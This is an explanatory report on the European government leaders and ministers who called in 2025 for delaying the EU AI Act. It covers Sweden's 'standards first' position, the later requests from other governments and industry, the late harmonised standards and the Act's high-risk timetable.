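# European government leaders who called for pausing the EU AI Act in 2025

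## The AI Act's timetable and the missing standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin later, in stages through August 2027. In June 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, became the first EU head of government reported to call for a pause in that rollout. By then, governments, companies and lobby groups were arguing over whether to keep the dates, move them, or hold back the fines. Much of the argument concerned the harmonised standards, technical documents that companies had expected to follow and that were still unfinished.

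The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the reference site European Sources, the European Parliament endorsed the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council of the EU, in which national ministers amend and adopt laws, followed on 21 May. The text appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. This did not by itself oblige companies to do anything, because each part of the Act had its own later date of application. The 2025 dispute was about those later dates.

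### Risk levels and original dates

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the second level, if they meet a long list of requirements. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's maker must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else carries minimal risk, and the Act leaves it largely unregulated.

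An AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons, and the reason determined when the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to it. The system may be, or be part of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law (the Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery). Or it may serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring exams, deciding on loans or selecting job applicants.

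The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, in a separate chapter. Their makers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society at large.

Article 113 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) set these dates:

| Original date | What was to start applying |
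|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; a duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI rules; national authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses; transparency duties; fines for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

When Kristersson spoke, then, the bans already applied and the general-purpose AI rules were weeks away. Those rules came with a grace period of a kind. Makers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply at all. The high-risk rules, which cover far more companies, were still more than a year off. (The EU later moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.)

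### A company that ranks job applicants

A company might sell software that compares applicants' CVs with a job description, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter the top five. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance classes such a tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision and could place women or people with disabilities lower. The Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as software that only schedules interviews, but the exemption never covers software that profiles people.

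To put a new version on the market from 2 August 2026, the company would have had to meet roughly these requirements. It would have needed a process for finding and reducing risks to applicants, maintained for as long as the product was in use. It would have had to check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and give employers instructions that include the software's accuracy. The software would have had to let recruiters understand a ranking and disregard it. The company would also have needed a quality management system, meaning written procedures and named responsibilities for all of this.

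The company must then prove that its product complies with the Act. For hiring software, the Act prescribes "internal control", which means the company checks its own work without an outside inspector. It signs a declaration of conformity, for which it is legally responsible, attaches the CE mark familiar from toys and appliances, and registers the product in an EU database.

The high-risk rules would apply to software already on sale before 2 August 2026 only if its design changed significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption may not have helped companies that constantly revise their software very much, since someone has to decide which revisions count as significant.

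Most of these requirements are imprecise. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", and accuracy must reach an "appropriate" level. The Act sets no numerical limit on how often a ranking may be wrong or how far men's and women's scores may differ. The standards were meant to supply such details.

### How harmonised standards work

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. A standard for the ranking software might set out which bias tests to run and how to record the results.

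The process begins with a formal request from the Commission, which for the AI Act went to the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC. They could have refused but accepted. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. According to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides from the two bodies for national officials, the committee's members come from more than 20 countries and include companies, researchers, consumer representatives and non-governmental organisations, who have to agree on the content. Commission staff attend the meetings but do not draft. After a public consultation, CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard.

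According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard has effect under the Act only after the Commission has checked that it matches the law and listed it in the Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, which lawyers call the presumption of conformity. An authority that doubts the company's ranking software would then have to show that it breaks the law.

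Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that does not apply one must describe how else it meets the Act's requirements. Article 113 did not make the original dates depend on the standards being ready, so the high-risk rules could have applied on 2 August 2026 without any in place. Arguments in 2025 that the law could not work without standards were therefore practical rather than legal.

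The practical concern was still serious. Without standards, the ranking company cannot rely on the presumption of conformity. It has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" means, write down its reasons, and accept that an authority may later disagree. It may also have to redo the work once a standard appears. Small firms, unlike larger ones, often cannot afford the lawyers and engineers needed to make these judgements.

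The lack of standards would have affected some companies more than the hiring company, which assesses itself either way and would only have been less certain that it complied. A maker of remote biometric identification systems may assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or an official substitute; otherwise it must bring in an outside assessor. Some manufacturers of regulated products would also have lost the option of skipping an outside check.

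Article 41 of the Act also provides a substitute for late standards. It allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards, if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely to be published in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. In April 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2025) that the Commission "might consider temporary alternative solutions" if the delay required them. Postponing the rules was therefore not the only possible response to late standards, but CEN and CENELEC were promising delivery in 2026, so it was debatable whether the conditions of Article 41 were met.

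### How late the standards were

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed it, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note last updated in October 2026. If they had met it, companies would have had about fifteen months to work with the standards before the first high-risk rules applied, minus the time the Commission needed for its review.

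In August 2024, the chair of the drafting group, Sebastian Hallensleben, already expected the standards to be delayed until the end of 2025, according to *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* (Brandstätter, 2024). By April 2025, CEN and CENELEC thought the work would probably run into 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025).

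The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the request of 2023. The Commission acknowledged that the two bodies had reported "significant delays" as early as September 2024, and it accepted that the subject was technically complex and new. It asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. The bodies had said two months before the decision that they would not finish before 2026, and they also missed the new deadline.

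In September 2025 the standards bodies gave the Council of the EU a more believable schedule, with mature drafts ready for public consultation in the last quarter of 2025 and the first finished standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Their slides listed the revised deadline as August 2026, which contradicts the text of the Commission's decision. On the new schedule, the first standards would arrive around the time the high-risk rules began to apply, or quite possibly later, and the Commission would still have to review them. The bodies blamed the delay on the difficulty of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

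A month later, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. But by October 2026, according to the European Parliament note, they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

The complaint that companies lacked the promised guidance was accurate, and the EU's lawmakers later accepted it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, gives the late standards as one reason why the burden of compliance had turned out "heavier than expected". Another was that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act needs.

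### The late code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is easy to confuse with the standards, was also overdue in June 2025. Makers of these models can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, which required it to be ready by 2 May 2025. That June, Inside Global Tech (2025), a law firm's blog, noted that the code had missed this deadline after a range of interested parties objected to the drafts.

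The code concerns companies like OpenAI or Mistral, not hiring software as such, and the rules it supports were to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the high-risk rules. Here too, the Act allowed the Commission to lay down common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by that day. The Commission did endorse a code, but the code gives no presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide. As of October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, so a halt to the general-purpose AI rules "until standards exist" would still be in effect.

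### Who can change the dates

The Act is a regulation, so it binds every member state directly, and no national government can postpone it. Because its dates are set in the text, only another EU law can change them. The Commission has to propose that law, and Parliament and the Council of the EU have to adopt it.

A prime minister has no formal role in passing EU laws. Heads of state and government meet in the European Council, which sets the EU's political direction but does not legislate. A prime minister can press the Commission to make a proposal, try to persuade other leaders to support it, and instruct the national minister who votes in the Council of the EU. That minister has nothing to vote on until the Commission makes a proposal.

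The EU can delay a law quickly when its institutions want to. In 2025 it passed a "stop the clock" directive on sustainability, which delayed parts of two laws on what large companies must report and check about their social and environmental impact. A law of this type changes when duties begin but not the duties themselves. Inside Global Tech counted less than seven weeks from the Commission's proposal to publication, one of the fastest EU legislative procedures ever. A year earlier, the EU had similarly delayed its deforestation law by twelve months.

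Even that pace would barely have been fast enough to delay the general-purpose AI rules, which applied from 2 August 2025. Parliament's last full session before the summer break was in the week of 7 July, so a proposal made in late June would have had about two weeks to pass. The high-risk rules were thirteen months away, which left ample time to postpone them if the Commission could be persuaded to propose it.

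## Sweden: what Ulf Kristersson asked for, and what companies asked for

Kristersson's call for a pause began with brief remarks to a committee of the Swedish parliament on 23 June 2025, in which he did not use the word "pause" for the AI Act. Two days later, his office confirmed that he would raise a pause with other EU leaders. In July he asked the Commission for a "grace period", which can mean something milder. Technology companies and lobby groups made their own demands in the same weeks, and some went further than his.

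### The speeches of February and June

Kristersson, who led the centre-right Moderate Party, had complained about European technology rules before. On 20 February 2025 he spoke at Techarena, a technology event in Stockholm. According to Newsio's *Europe risks becoming a ‘museum’ if it doesn’t innovate in AI* (2025), he warned that Europe could become a "museum" unless it deregulated and softened its strict curbs on AI. He linked this to growth, saying the American and Chinese economies had grown far faster than Europe's for twenty years.

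Kristersson made a more specific argument on 23 June, when he told the Swedish parliament's EU committee what he planned to say at that week's European Council meeting in Brussels. The government consults the committee before these meetings. The Riksdag's *Information och samråd inför möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025) is the verbatim record. The United States had just bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and he spent most of his time on the Middle East, Ukraine, defence, migration and organised crime.

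Kristersson raised the AI Act while discussing competitiveness, just after citing the EU's sustainability reporting rules as a case where lawmakers worked on the principle "more is more". He said another example of confusing EU rules was that the AI Act would take effect without common standards. He saw an obvious risk that Europe would keep falling behind in technology and that new products would not reach the European market, which would hold back enterprise, innovation and investment. "I will point this out at the meeting," he said in Swedish.

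Kristersson gave no example of a product that Europeans might miss, proposed no new date, and did not say which of the Act's duties he had in mind. Members of the Left Party and the Centre Party talked that morning about pausing the EU's association agreement with Israel, not the AI Act. For "take effect", Kristersson loosely used *träda i kraft*, "enter into force", which the Act had done ten months earlier. He must have meant the rules that did not yet apply, but these included both the general-purpose AI rules and the high-risk rules.

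All eight parties in parliament had a speaker at the meeting, but only Kristersson mentioned AI. Matilda Ernkrans, a Social Democrat, criticised the EU's wider drive to simplify its rules, which she thought could endanger the environment and protections for workers. The Centre Party and the Christian Democrats welcomed simplification. At the end the chair noted support for the government's position, with one dissent from the Left Party about international law and asylum. The committee therefore let the AI passage through without debate, though Kristersson had announced only that he would point out a problem.

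### How "confusing" became "pause"

Politico reported the remarks the same day, and the story that spread in English was about a delay. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*, which drew on Politico's coverage, said Kristersson was going to Brussels to argue for postponing the rollout. It also quoted his line about standards in a translation that closely matches the Swedish record, but that record does not mention a postponement.

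The best evidence that Kristersson wanted a pause came on Wednesday 25 June. According to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, his office confirmed that he would raise pausing the Act's implementation at the European Council that week. A spokesperson also confirmed that he had called the rules "confusing". Privacy Daily described him as the first head of government to call for a pause. It did not quote the spokesperson using the word "pause", but his office could have said so then if it thought the press had misread his speech, and it did not.

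Reuters, in a story carried by the American radio station KFGO, wrote that Kristersson had asked the EU to pause the Act, which seems fair given his office's confirmation. Sifted, a start-up news site, wrote in an article that BeBeez reposted that he was "demanding" that the EU freeze its plans to enforce the rules. That is harder to support, because neither his speech nor his office's confirmation contained such a demand, and freezing enforcement is different from moving the dates on which duties begin.

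### What he told the other leaders

Four days after the European Council met on 26 June, Jessica Rosencrantz, Sweden's EU minister, reported back to the same committee. According to the Riksdag's *Återrapport från möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025), she said that Ukraine, the Middle East, defence and the EU's role in the world had dominated the summit. Her prepared account did not mention AI, but while answering questions about other subjects she said, in one sentence, that the prime minister had also raised the AI rules and the need to get common standards in place.

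Kristersson had not used the word "pause", but Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, a member of parliament for the Centre Party, then asked how the government was pushing for "a pause for the AI Act". She said her party had voted against the Act, and she favoured a pause so that Sweden would not fall behind. She also pointed out that the summit's written conclusions described the Act as an important milestone, which suggests that Kristersson had not changed the other leaders' views much.

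Rosencrantz replied that companies need to know which standards to follow. For that reason, she said, the prime minister had told the other leaders at the summit that standards must be in place before Sweden pushes for "full incorporation" of the regulation. She neither used the word "pause" nor objected to it, and she expected the discussion to continue.

This amounts to a pause with no end date, since it would last until the standards were ready. It is less clear how much of the Act it would cover. "Incorporation" normally means writing an EU directive into national law, a step the AI Act does not need. Rosencrantz presumably meant applying the rules that had not yet taken effect. If so, the word "full" may have left room for some of them to start on time.

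### The July letter

In July, Kristersson wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen about an upcoming package of changes to EU digital laws. He asked for a grace period for the AI Act, attention to overlapping rules, and a reform of the telecoms sector. MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) made the letter public in September.

A grace period may differ from a pause. During a grace period, the duties may already apply while authorities hold off on punishing breaches, or some companies may get longer to comply than others. In the first case, a company that sells hiring software would still have to prepare for the original date, whereas under "standards first" it could wait. MLex's summary does not give the length of the grace period or the duties it would cover, so the letter may have been a retreat from the June position or the same position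 under a new name.

The Swedish government's *Simplification proposals* (2025), a 43-page document also dated July, lists EU laws by Commission department. Under the department responsible for digital policy, it lists only NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and not the AI Act. But in the Swedish government's *Statement of Government EU Policy 12 November 2025* (2025), ministers told parliament that they had presented concrete proposals for simplifying the rules on AI.

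### What companies asked for

Businesses were asking for a delay before Kristersson spoke. On 4 June the law firm DLA Piper explained the reasons for "calls to pause" the Act in *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*. It said technology organisations had first complained that lawmakers were negotiating key provisions too fast. Once the Act was law, it said, many organisations complained that the guidance they needed to comply was coming too slowly. On 6 June a Polish official promoted a "stop-the-clock" for parts of the Act at a meeting of EU ministers, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*.

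On 26 June, the day of the summit, CCIA Europe also called for "a bold 'stop-the-clock' intervention", Biometric Update reported. The group is the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Alphabet and Meta. CCIA Europe's senior vice president, Daniel Friedlaender, said that critical parts of the Act were still missing "just weeks before rules kick in". He was referring to the overdue code of practice and the rules for general-purpose models, which several of the association's members make.

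The founders' letter followed on 1 July. Johannes Schildt, founder and former head of the Stockholm healthcare company Kry, began drafting it the week before, and close to 30 founders and investors backed it, according to BeBeez. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) reports that they wanted the EU to pause the Act until there was legal clarity. They too pointed to the late code of practice. They wrote that a "well-calibrated pause" would not be "delay for delay's sake", and called the existing schedule a "rushed ticking time bomb".

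Two days later, the heads of nearly 50 major European companies published the most specific request, asking the Commission to propose "a two-year 'clock-stop'", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Irene Veth, of the consultancy Publyon, says they wanted to pause the general-purpose AI rules due in August 2025 and the high-risk rules due in August 2026. The executives blamed unclear and overlapping regulations, a complaint that new standards would only partly have addressed.

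Some reports confused these campaigns. TechDefused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* said that more than 45 European companies, including Alphabet and Meta, were behind the executives' letter. Neither is European, and both belong to CCIA Europe, so the article seems to have mixed up the letter with the lobby group's statement from the week before. The mistake makes a campaign by European companies look like one run by the American firms that the general-purpose AI rules would affect most.

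Almega, the employers' organisation for Sweden's service companies, set out its requests in *Feedback to the European Commission regarding the Digital Omnibus*, dated 14 October 2025. It asked for at least 24 more months before the high-risk rules applied, but only a "grace period" for the code of practice on general-purpose AI. Almega's request separated the two sets of rules more carefully than any of the others.

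| Date in 2025 | Who | Request | What they said was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–30 June | Kristersson | Standards first, then the rest of the Act | No common standards |
| 26 June | CCIA Europe | Stop the clock | Critical parts missing weeks before rules apply |
| 1 July | Founders and investors | Pause until there is legal clarity | Late code of practice |
| 3 July | Chief executives | Two-year stop for general-purpose and high-risk rules | Unclear, overlapping rules |
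| July | Kristersson | Grace period | Overlapping digital rules, among other complaints |
| 14 October | Almega | At least 24 more months for high-risk rules; grace period for the code | Too little time after guidelines and standards |

### Who influenced whom

In one case, a politician clearly influenced companies. Schildt began writing the letter shortly after Kristersson's call, which he said had inspired him, and its signatories cited the prime minister's warning that Europe could fall behind. Within about a week of the call, founders elsewhere in Europe could sign the letter. But Kristersson had complained about missing standards, which mainly concern high-risk systems, and the founders used his warning to argue about a late code for general-purpose models.

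It is much harder to show that companies had persuaded Kristersson in the first place, though the Swedish technology industry had certainly tried to influence policy. In *Efterlängtade förenklingsförslag på bordet i Bryssel* (November 2025), the industry's lobby group, TechSverige, said that it had long pushed for more workable rules with the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise and European partners. It traced some of its proposals, including one on adapting the AI Act, to a report from spring 2024. It also thanked the government and some Swedish members of the European Parliament for driving these issues, and said that their work had "produced results".

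Kristersson's government had therefore probably heard the industry's case before June 2025, but this does not establish that the government acted because of it. Lobby groups have reasons to claim credit for policies they like, and Kristersson had been arguing for lighter regulation anyway.

The shared wording is even weaker evidence. "Stop the clock" was already the usual name for the EU's delay of its sustainability rules earlier that year, so anyone in Brussels who wanted the same for AI would have used it. "Pause" and "grace period" are ordinary terms. The standards bodies had said publicly in April that the standards were late, so no one needed to hear it from a lobbyist. Much better evidence would be a dated meeting, a draft passed from a company to the prime minister's office, or an unusual phrase or error that both sides repeated.

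Kristersson could have taken the idea of a delay from companies or from other governments, since several governments and a large part of the industry were discussing one by late June. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, quoted by Biometric Update, said the US government had reportedly asked the EU to stop enforcing the Act, and called the idea of a pause "a loss of nerve".

### How far missing standards justify a delay

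Kristersson's argument is strongest for the high-risk rules. *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy association IAPP, estimated that companies would have at most one year to learn what good compliance looked like and put it into practice, including across their supply chains. Almega said companies generally need up to two years to adapt to new standards. Almega had an interest in giving a high estimate, but the standards bodies' schedule left less than even one year before the high-risk rules began.

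His warning about lost products is also plausible, but he overstated how direct the effect would be. A maker of hiring software could still have sold a new product without a standard, though a small firm might have decided to wait. A missing standard could have delayed a launch much longer if it forced the maker to use an outside assessor.

The "standards first" argument works poorly for the general-purpose AI rules, because the Commission had not requested standards for them. CCIA Europe and the founders had a better complaint about these rules, since the code of practice was a few months late. The Commission received the final code in July. Makers of general-purpose models could fairly say that this left them only weeks to prepare, but a two-year pause was a large remedy for that delay.

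Waiting for standards also creates a problem that the Swedish government did not address. The committee drafting the standards would in effect decide when the high-risk rules started, and companies on the committee that wanted a longer delay would have had little reason to hurry. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, so an open-ended pause would have left most of the high-risk rules without a start date. The two-year pause that the chief executives requested would have avoided this because its length was fixed, although it could have ended before the standards were ready.

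Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative in the European Parliament, made a narrower request in the same week as Kristersson's speech. She said the EU should stop the clock for "certain parts" of the Act if the standards were not ready in time. This fits the evidence better than a general pause because it delays only the rules that depend on standards, and leaves the general-purpose AI rules alone unless someone can give a separate reason for moving them. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise later took a similar position in *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025), published that November. It endorsed holding back the high-risk rules until standards and other support were in place, and advised companies to keep preparing in the meantime.

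## Other governments: who wanted a delay and who resisted

Poland, Czechia and Germany had proposed or welcomed a delay before Kristersson did. Ministers and deputy ministers, rather than heads of government, spoke for them at a meeting of EU digital ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025, more than two weeks before he addressed the Swedish parliament's EU committee. The leaders of Germany and France backed a delay only in November, when the Commission was about to propose one. Spain objected to a delay in June, and the 27 governments were still divided in late September.

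### Poland: first the dates, then the fines

Poland held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2025, which let it put topics on the ministers' agenda. For their 6 June meeting, it wrote a note on simplifying digital laws, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025). One row in the note's long table of possible remedies suggests reusing the "stop the clock" method from the sustainability rules to postpone technology laws "if compliance tools like standards are not available". The laws listed as examples are the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products.

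*Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described this as a proposal by the Polish government, but Poland presented the table in its note as a summary of ideas that stakeholders had raised repeatedly, "offered for further analysis". Most of the ideas about the AI Act would have made compliance easier rather than given companies more time. They included vouchers to help small firms pay for assessments, a faster procedure for simple high-risk systems sold in small numbers, and more use of sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The note was an "any other business" item, so ministers had nothing to vote on.

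Besides passing the idea on, Poland backed it. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, promoted a "stop-the-clock" in the meeting's public session, Agence Europe reported.

The note also contains better evidence of a link between business and a government than anything known about Sweden. On 10 April, Poland had held a roundtable on simplifying digital rules with the Commission and industry associations. The thirteen listed participants included BusinessEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. Poland did not record which organisation suggested the delay, and it had also received written contributions from others, but the idea evidently came to the ministers from outside government.

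In an interview five days after the meeting (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*), Standerski said any delay should depend on whether the compliance tools were ready. These tools were the standards for high-risk systems and the code of practice for general-purpose models. He opposed an unconditional pause. "It's not about freezing the enforcement," he said, citing what other member states had told him.

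Standerski saw two ways a delay could fail. Some people feared that if the start date depended on a condition, the rules would never apply. Others feared that if the EU postponed them by six months, "nothing will change and we will be in the same situation". The "standards first" position that Kristersson took to Brussels two weeks later raises the first concern. Standerski had no ready solution and said governments needed to discuss the problem at length.

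The general-purpose AI rules were more urgent, because they would apply on 2 August and the Commission did not expect to propose changes until the last quarter of the year. Standerski suggested an informal agreement under which the Commission would not take member states to the European Court of Justice for failing to implement the rules. This would probably have done little for companies like OpenAI or Mistral, because the Commission itself supervises the makers of general-purpose models and could not fine them until August 2026.

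By September, Poland was asking for a milder measure, a six- to twelve-month suspension of fines for breaches of the high-risk rules. It made the proposal in an informal paper for a Council working group, according to *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. National authorities would have kept their other enforcement powers. Poland argued that small companies in particular could not prepare properly without standards and guidance, and that they might face disproportionate costs or move to countries with lighter rules. It also asked the Commission and member states to recognise other ways of complying where standards did not yet exist.

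Under this proposal, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would still have had to check its training data and write its documentation by 2 August 2026. An authority could have inspected the company's work and presumably told it to correct mistakes, but could not have fined it until February or August 2027. The company would therefore have had a reason to keep preparing, which a long postponement might have removed.

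Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that data protection authorities had shown similar leniency after the two "Schrems" rulings, giving companies time to adjust when the EU's top court changed the rules for sending personal data abroad. He thought companies would be unwise to treat a pause as permission to ignore the Act.

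The suspension would have done nothing, though, for companies that needed an outside assessor because there were no standards to apply.

### Czechia and Denmark

Jan Kavalírek, Czechia's deputy minister of industry and trade, made the most far-reaching request on 6 June. Andrews reports that he suggested a two-year delay for every part of the AI Act not yet in place. He said that meeting the requirements, "given the scale and complexity, requires more time, especially for private stakeholders". But the German technology news site heise reports in *AI Regulation* that Czechia wanted to postpone only some of the parts that did not yet apply.

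If Andrews is right, Czechia asked for much the same delay as the chief executives of nearly 50 companies did four weeks later. A two-year delay would have moved the general-purpose AI rules to August 2027 and the high-risk rules to August 2028 and August 2029, later than the dates the EU eventually adopted. Kavalírek's reason was also broader than Kristersson's. A company may need more time with a complex law even when all the standards are ready, so his argument could support delaying rules that never depended on standards. But it does not explain why all the rules should be delayed by the same two years.

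According to heise, Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called at the same meeting for a general moratorium on new digital rules, and for a reform of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to remove barriers to developing AI. A moratorium on new rules would not have changed the dates of the AI Act, which the EU had already passed.

Denmark took over the Council presidency in July and reopened discussion of the AI Act's timetable with the other governments. In a discussion note of 23 September, it asked them whether the late standards could justify a "pause". Agence Europe reported this under the headline *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

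In an interview for Stieffatre on 10 October (*Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*), Olsen called a pause legitimate and welcome because the standards for high-risk systems were late. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" she said of companies, and added, "It's our fault if we're not ready." She also presented the pause as central to simplifying EU law and reducing burdens on industry. Denmark was now openly supporting a delay while chairing the governments' discussion of one, a role that normally calls for some neutrality.

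She somewhat overstates the problem in her question, since most companies could comply without standards, though it would be harder. Her admission of fault is more persuasive, because companies had no control over when the EU would issue the standards and guidelines, and it seems unfair to make them bear all the consequences of the delay.

Stieffatre lists Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as other supporters of pausing parts of the Act, but does not name their speakers or give the length of the pause they wanted. The list is therefore weak evidence of what their prime ministers thought. Standerski, Kavalírek and Olsen spoke for their governments, and their prime ministers may have agreed with them, but a deputy minister's remark at a meeting in Luxembourg is not a public call by a head of government.

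### Germany and France before the Berlin summit

Germany's position became firmer between June and November. On 6 June its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said Germany was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines", according to the German news service Table.Media. He blamed the missing standards, as Kristersson later did. His statement fell short of asking for a delay, and he did not say how long an extension should be.

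On 29 August the French and German governments met and adopted an economic agenda. They promised to send the Commission a joint proposal to simplify EU rules, "in particular regarding AI, cyber and data policy", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. Simplifying the rules does not necessarily mean delaying them.

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said on 18 November 2025 that France and Germany both supported a one-year delay of the Act's high-risk rules, according to *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025). She was speaking at a summit in Berlin on "digital sovereignty", which roughly means making Europe less dependent on foreign technology companies. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) reports that she said the Act came with "too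 many uncertainties", which were slowing innovation while the United States and China led the AI race.

Wildberger also backed the delay that day, but the standards were no longer his only reason. He told the summit that the world was moving so fast that "we have to continuously rework the rules", and that he preferred a "learn-by-mistakes" approach in which companies build products first and then examine how they work. This is an objection to the Act's design, because the high-risk rules require a company to find and reduce risks before it sells a product, and a year's delay would not change that requirement.

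### What Merz and Macron said

Most accounts of the speeches by Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron at the Berlin summit describe their remarks on regulation in general. According to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025), Merz called for "a radical simplification of our regulatory practices" and Macron said "we have to innovate before regulating". The German Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* quotes Merz opposing "unnecessary regulation" in EU digital law but does not mention a delay to the AI Act.

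Three other reports do connect the leaders or their governments with one:

- heise's *Sovereignty Summit* reports that both men welcomed a one-year postponement of the high-risk rules. It wrongly describes these as rules for large language models.
- AllMind AI's *Macron Says Germany, France Seek to Delay High-Risk AI Rules* attributes the joint request for twelve months to Macron personally, and quotes him calling the delay necessary "to accelerate our innovation agenda". AllMind AI sells automated analysis to investors, and the page reads like a machine summary of a news story, so it is weak evidence by itself.
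- The blog Healthy Living Guide (2025) reposted a version of the AFP story that cites a statement from Berlin after the summit. In that statement, France and Germany called for a twelve-month postponement of parts of the Act.

The request was therefore a joint position of the two governments, and a minister announced it first. MLex published Le Hénanff's remarks at 12:25 Berlin time, before Macron flew in that afternoon. Macron probably repeated the request. Merz endorsed the delay, but none of these reports quotes him asking for twelve months. Macron is France's head of state, not its head of government, so Merz is the only head of government besides Kristersson for whom there is reasonable evidence of support in 2025. Merz's support came five months after Kristersson's.

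The timing also makes the two leaders' support less significant than Kristersson's call. In June the Commission had made no proposal. By 18 November a draft had leaked, and Armangau and Genovese reported that it would delay the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027. France and Germany were asking for a shorter delay. The leaders were supporting a change that the Commission planned to announce the next day. Their August agenda suggests that their governments intended to influence the draft, and they may have done so in private during the autumn, but the summit came too late to affect it.

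France and Germany's report on the summit to other ministers, dated 2 December, did not mention the delay (Council of the EU, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty*, 2025). Merz later asked for a more permanent change. At the Hannover Messe industrial fair in spring 2026, he said he would try to free industrial AI from the "too narrow corset" of the EU's rules, according to heise's *Hannover Messe*. That would exempt some products from the Act instead of only giving their makers more time.

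For the company that sells hiring software, the governments' requests would have had quite different effects:

| Proposal | High-risk duties begin | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Poland, September 2025 | August 2026 | February or August 2027 |
| Germany and France, November 2025 | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| Law adopted in 2026 | December 2027 | December 2027 |
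| Czechia, June 2025 | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| Sweden, June 2025 | When standards are in place | When standards are in place |

### Spain, the Netherlands and the case against a delay

Spain's minister of digital transformation, Óscar López Águeda, objected most clearly at the June meeting. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said, according to Andrews. López supported simpler AI rules but did not want simplification to become deregulation. He noted that the EU already had ways to help businesses comply, such as sandboxes.

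Poland also wanted more sandboxes, so the two governments' positions were closer than their slogans suggest. But a sandbox can admit only a limited number of companies, and it does not help the rest work out what "sufficiently representative" training data means. López's remark about synchronising clocks is also vague enough to allow some changes to the dates so that the rules and the standards arrive together.

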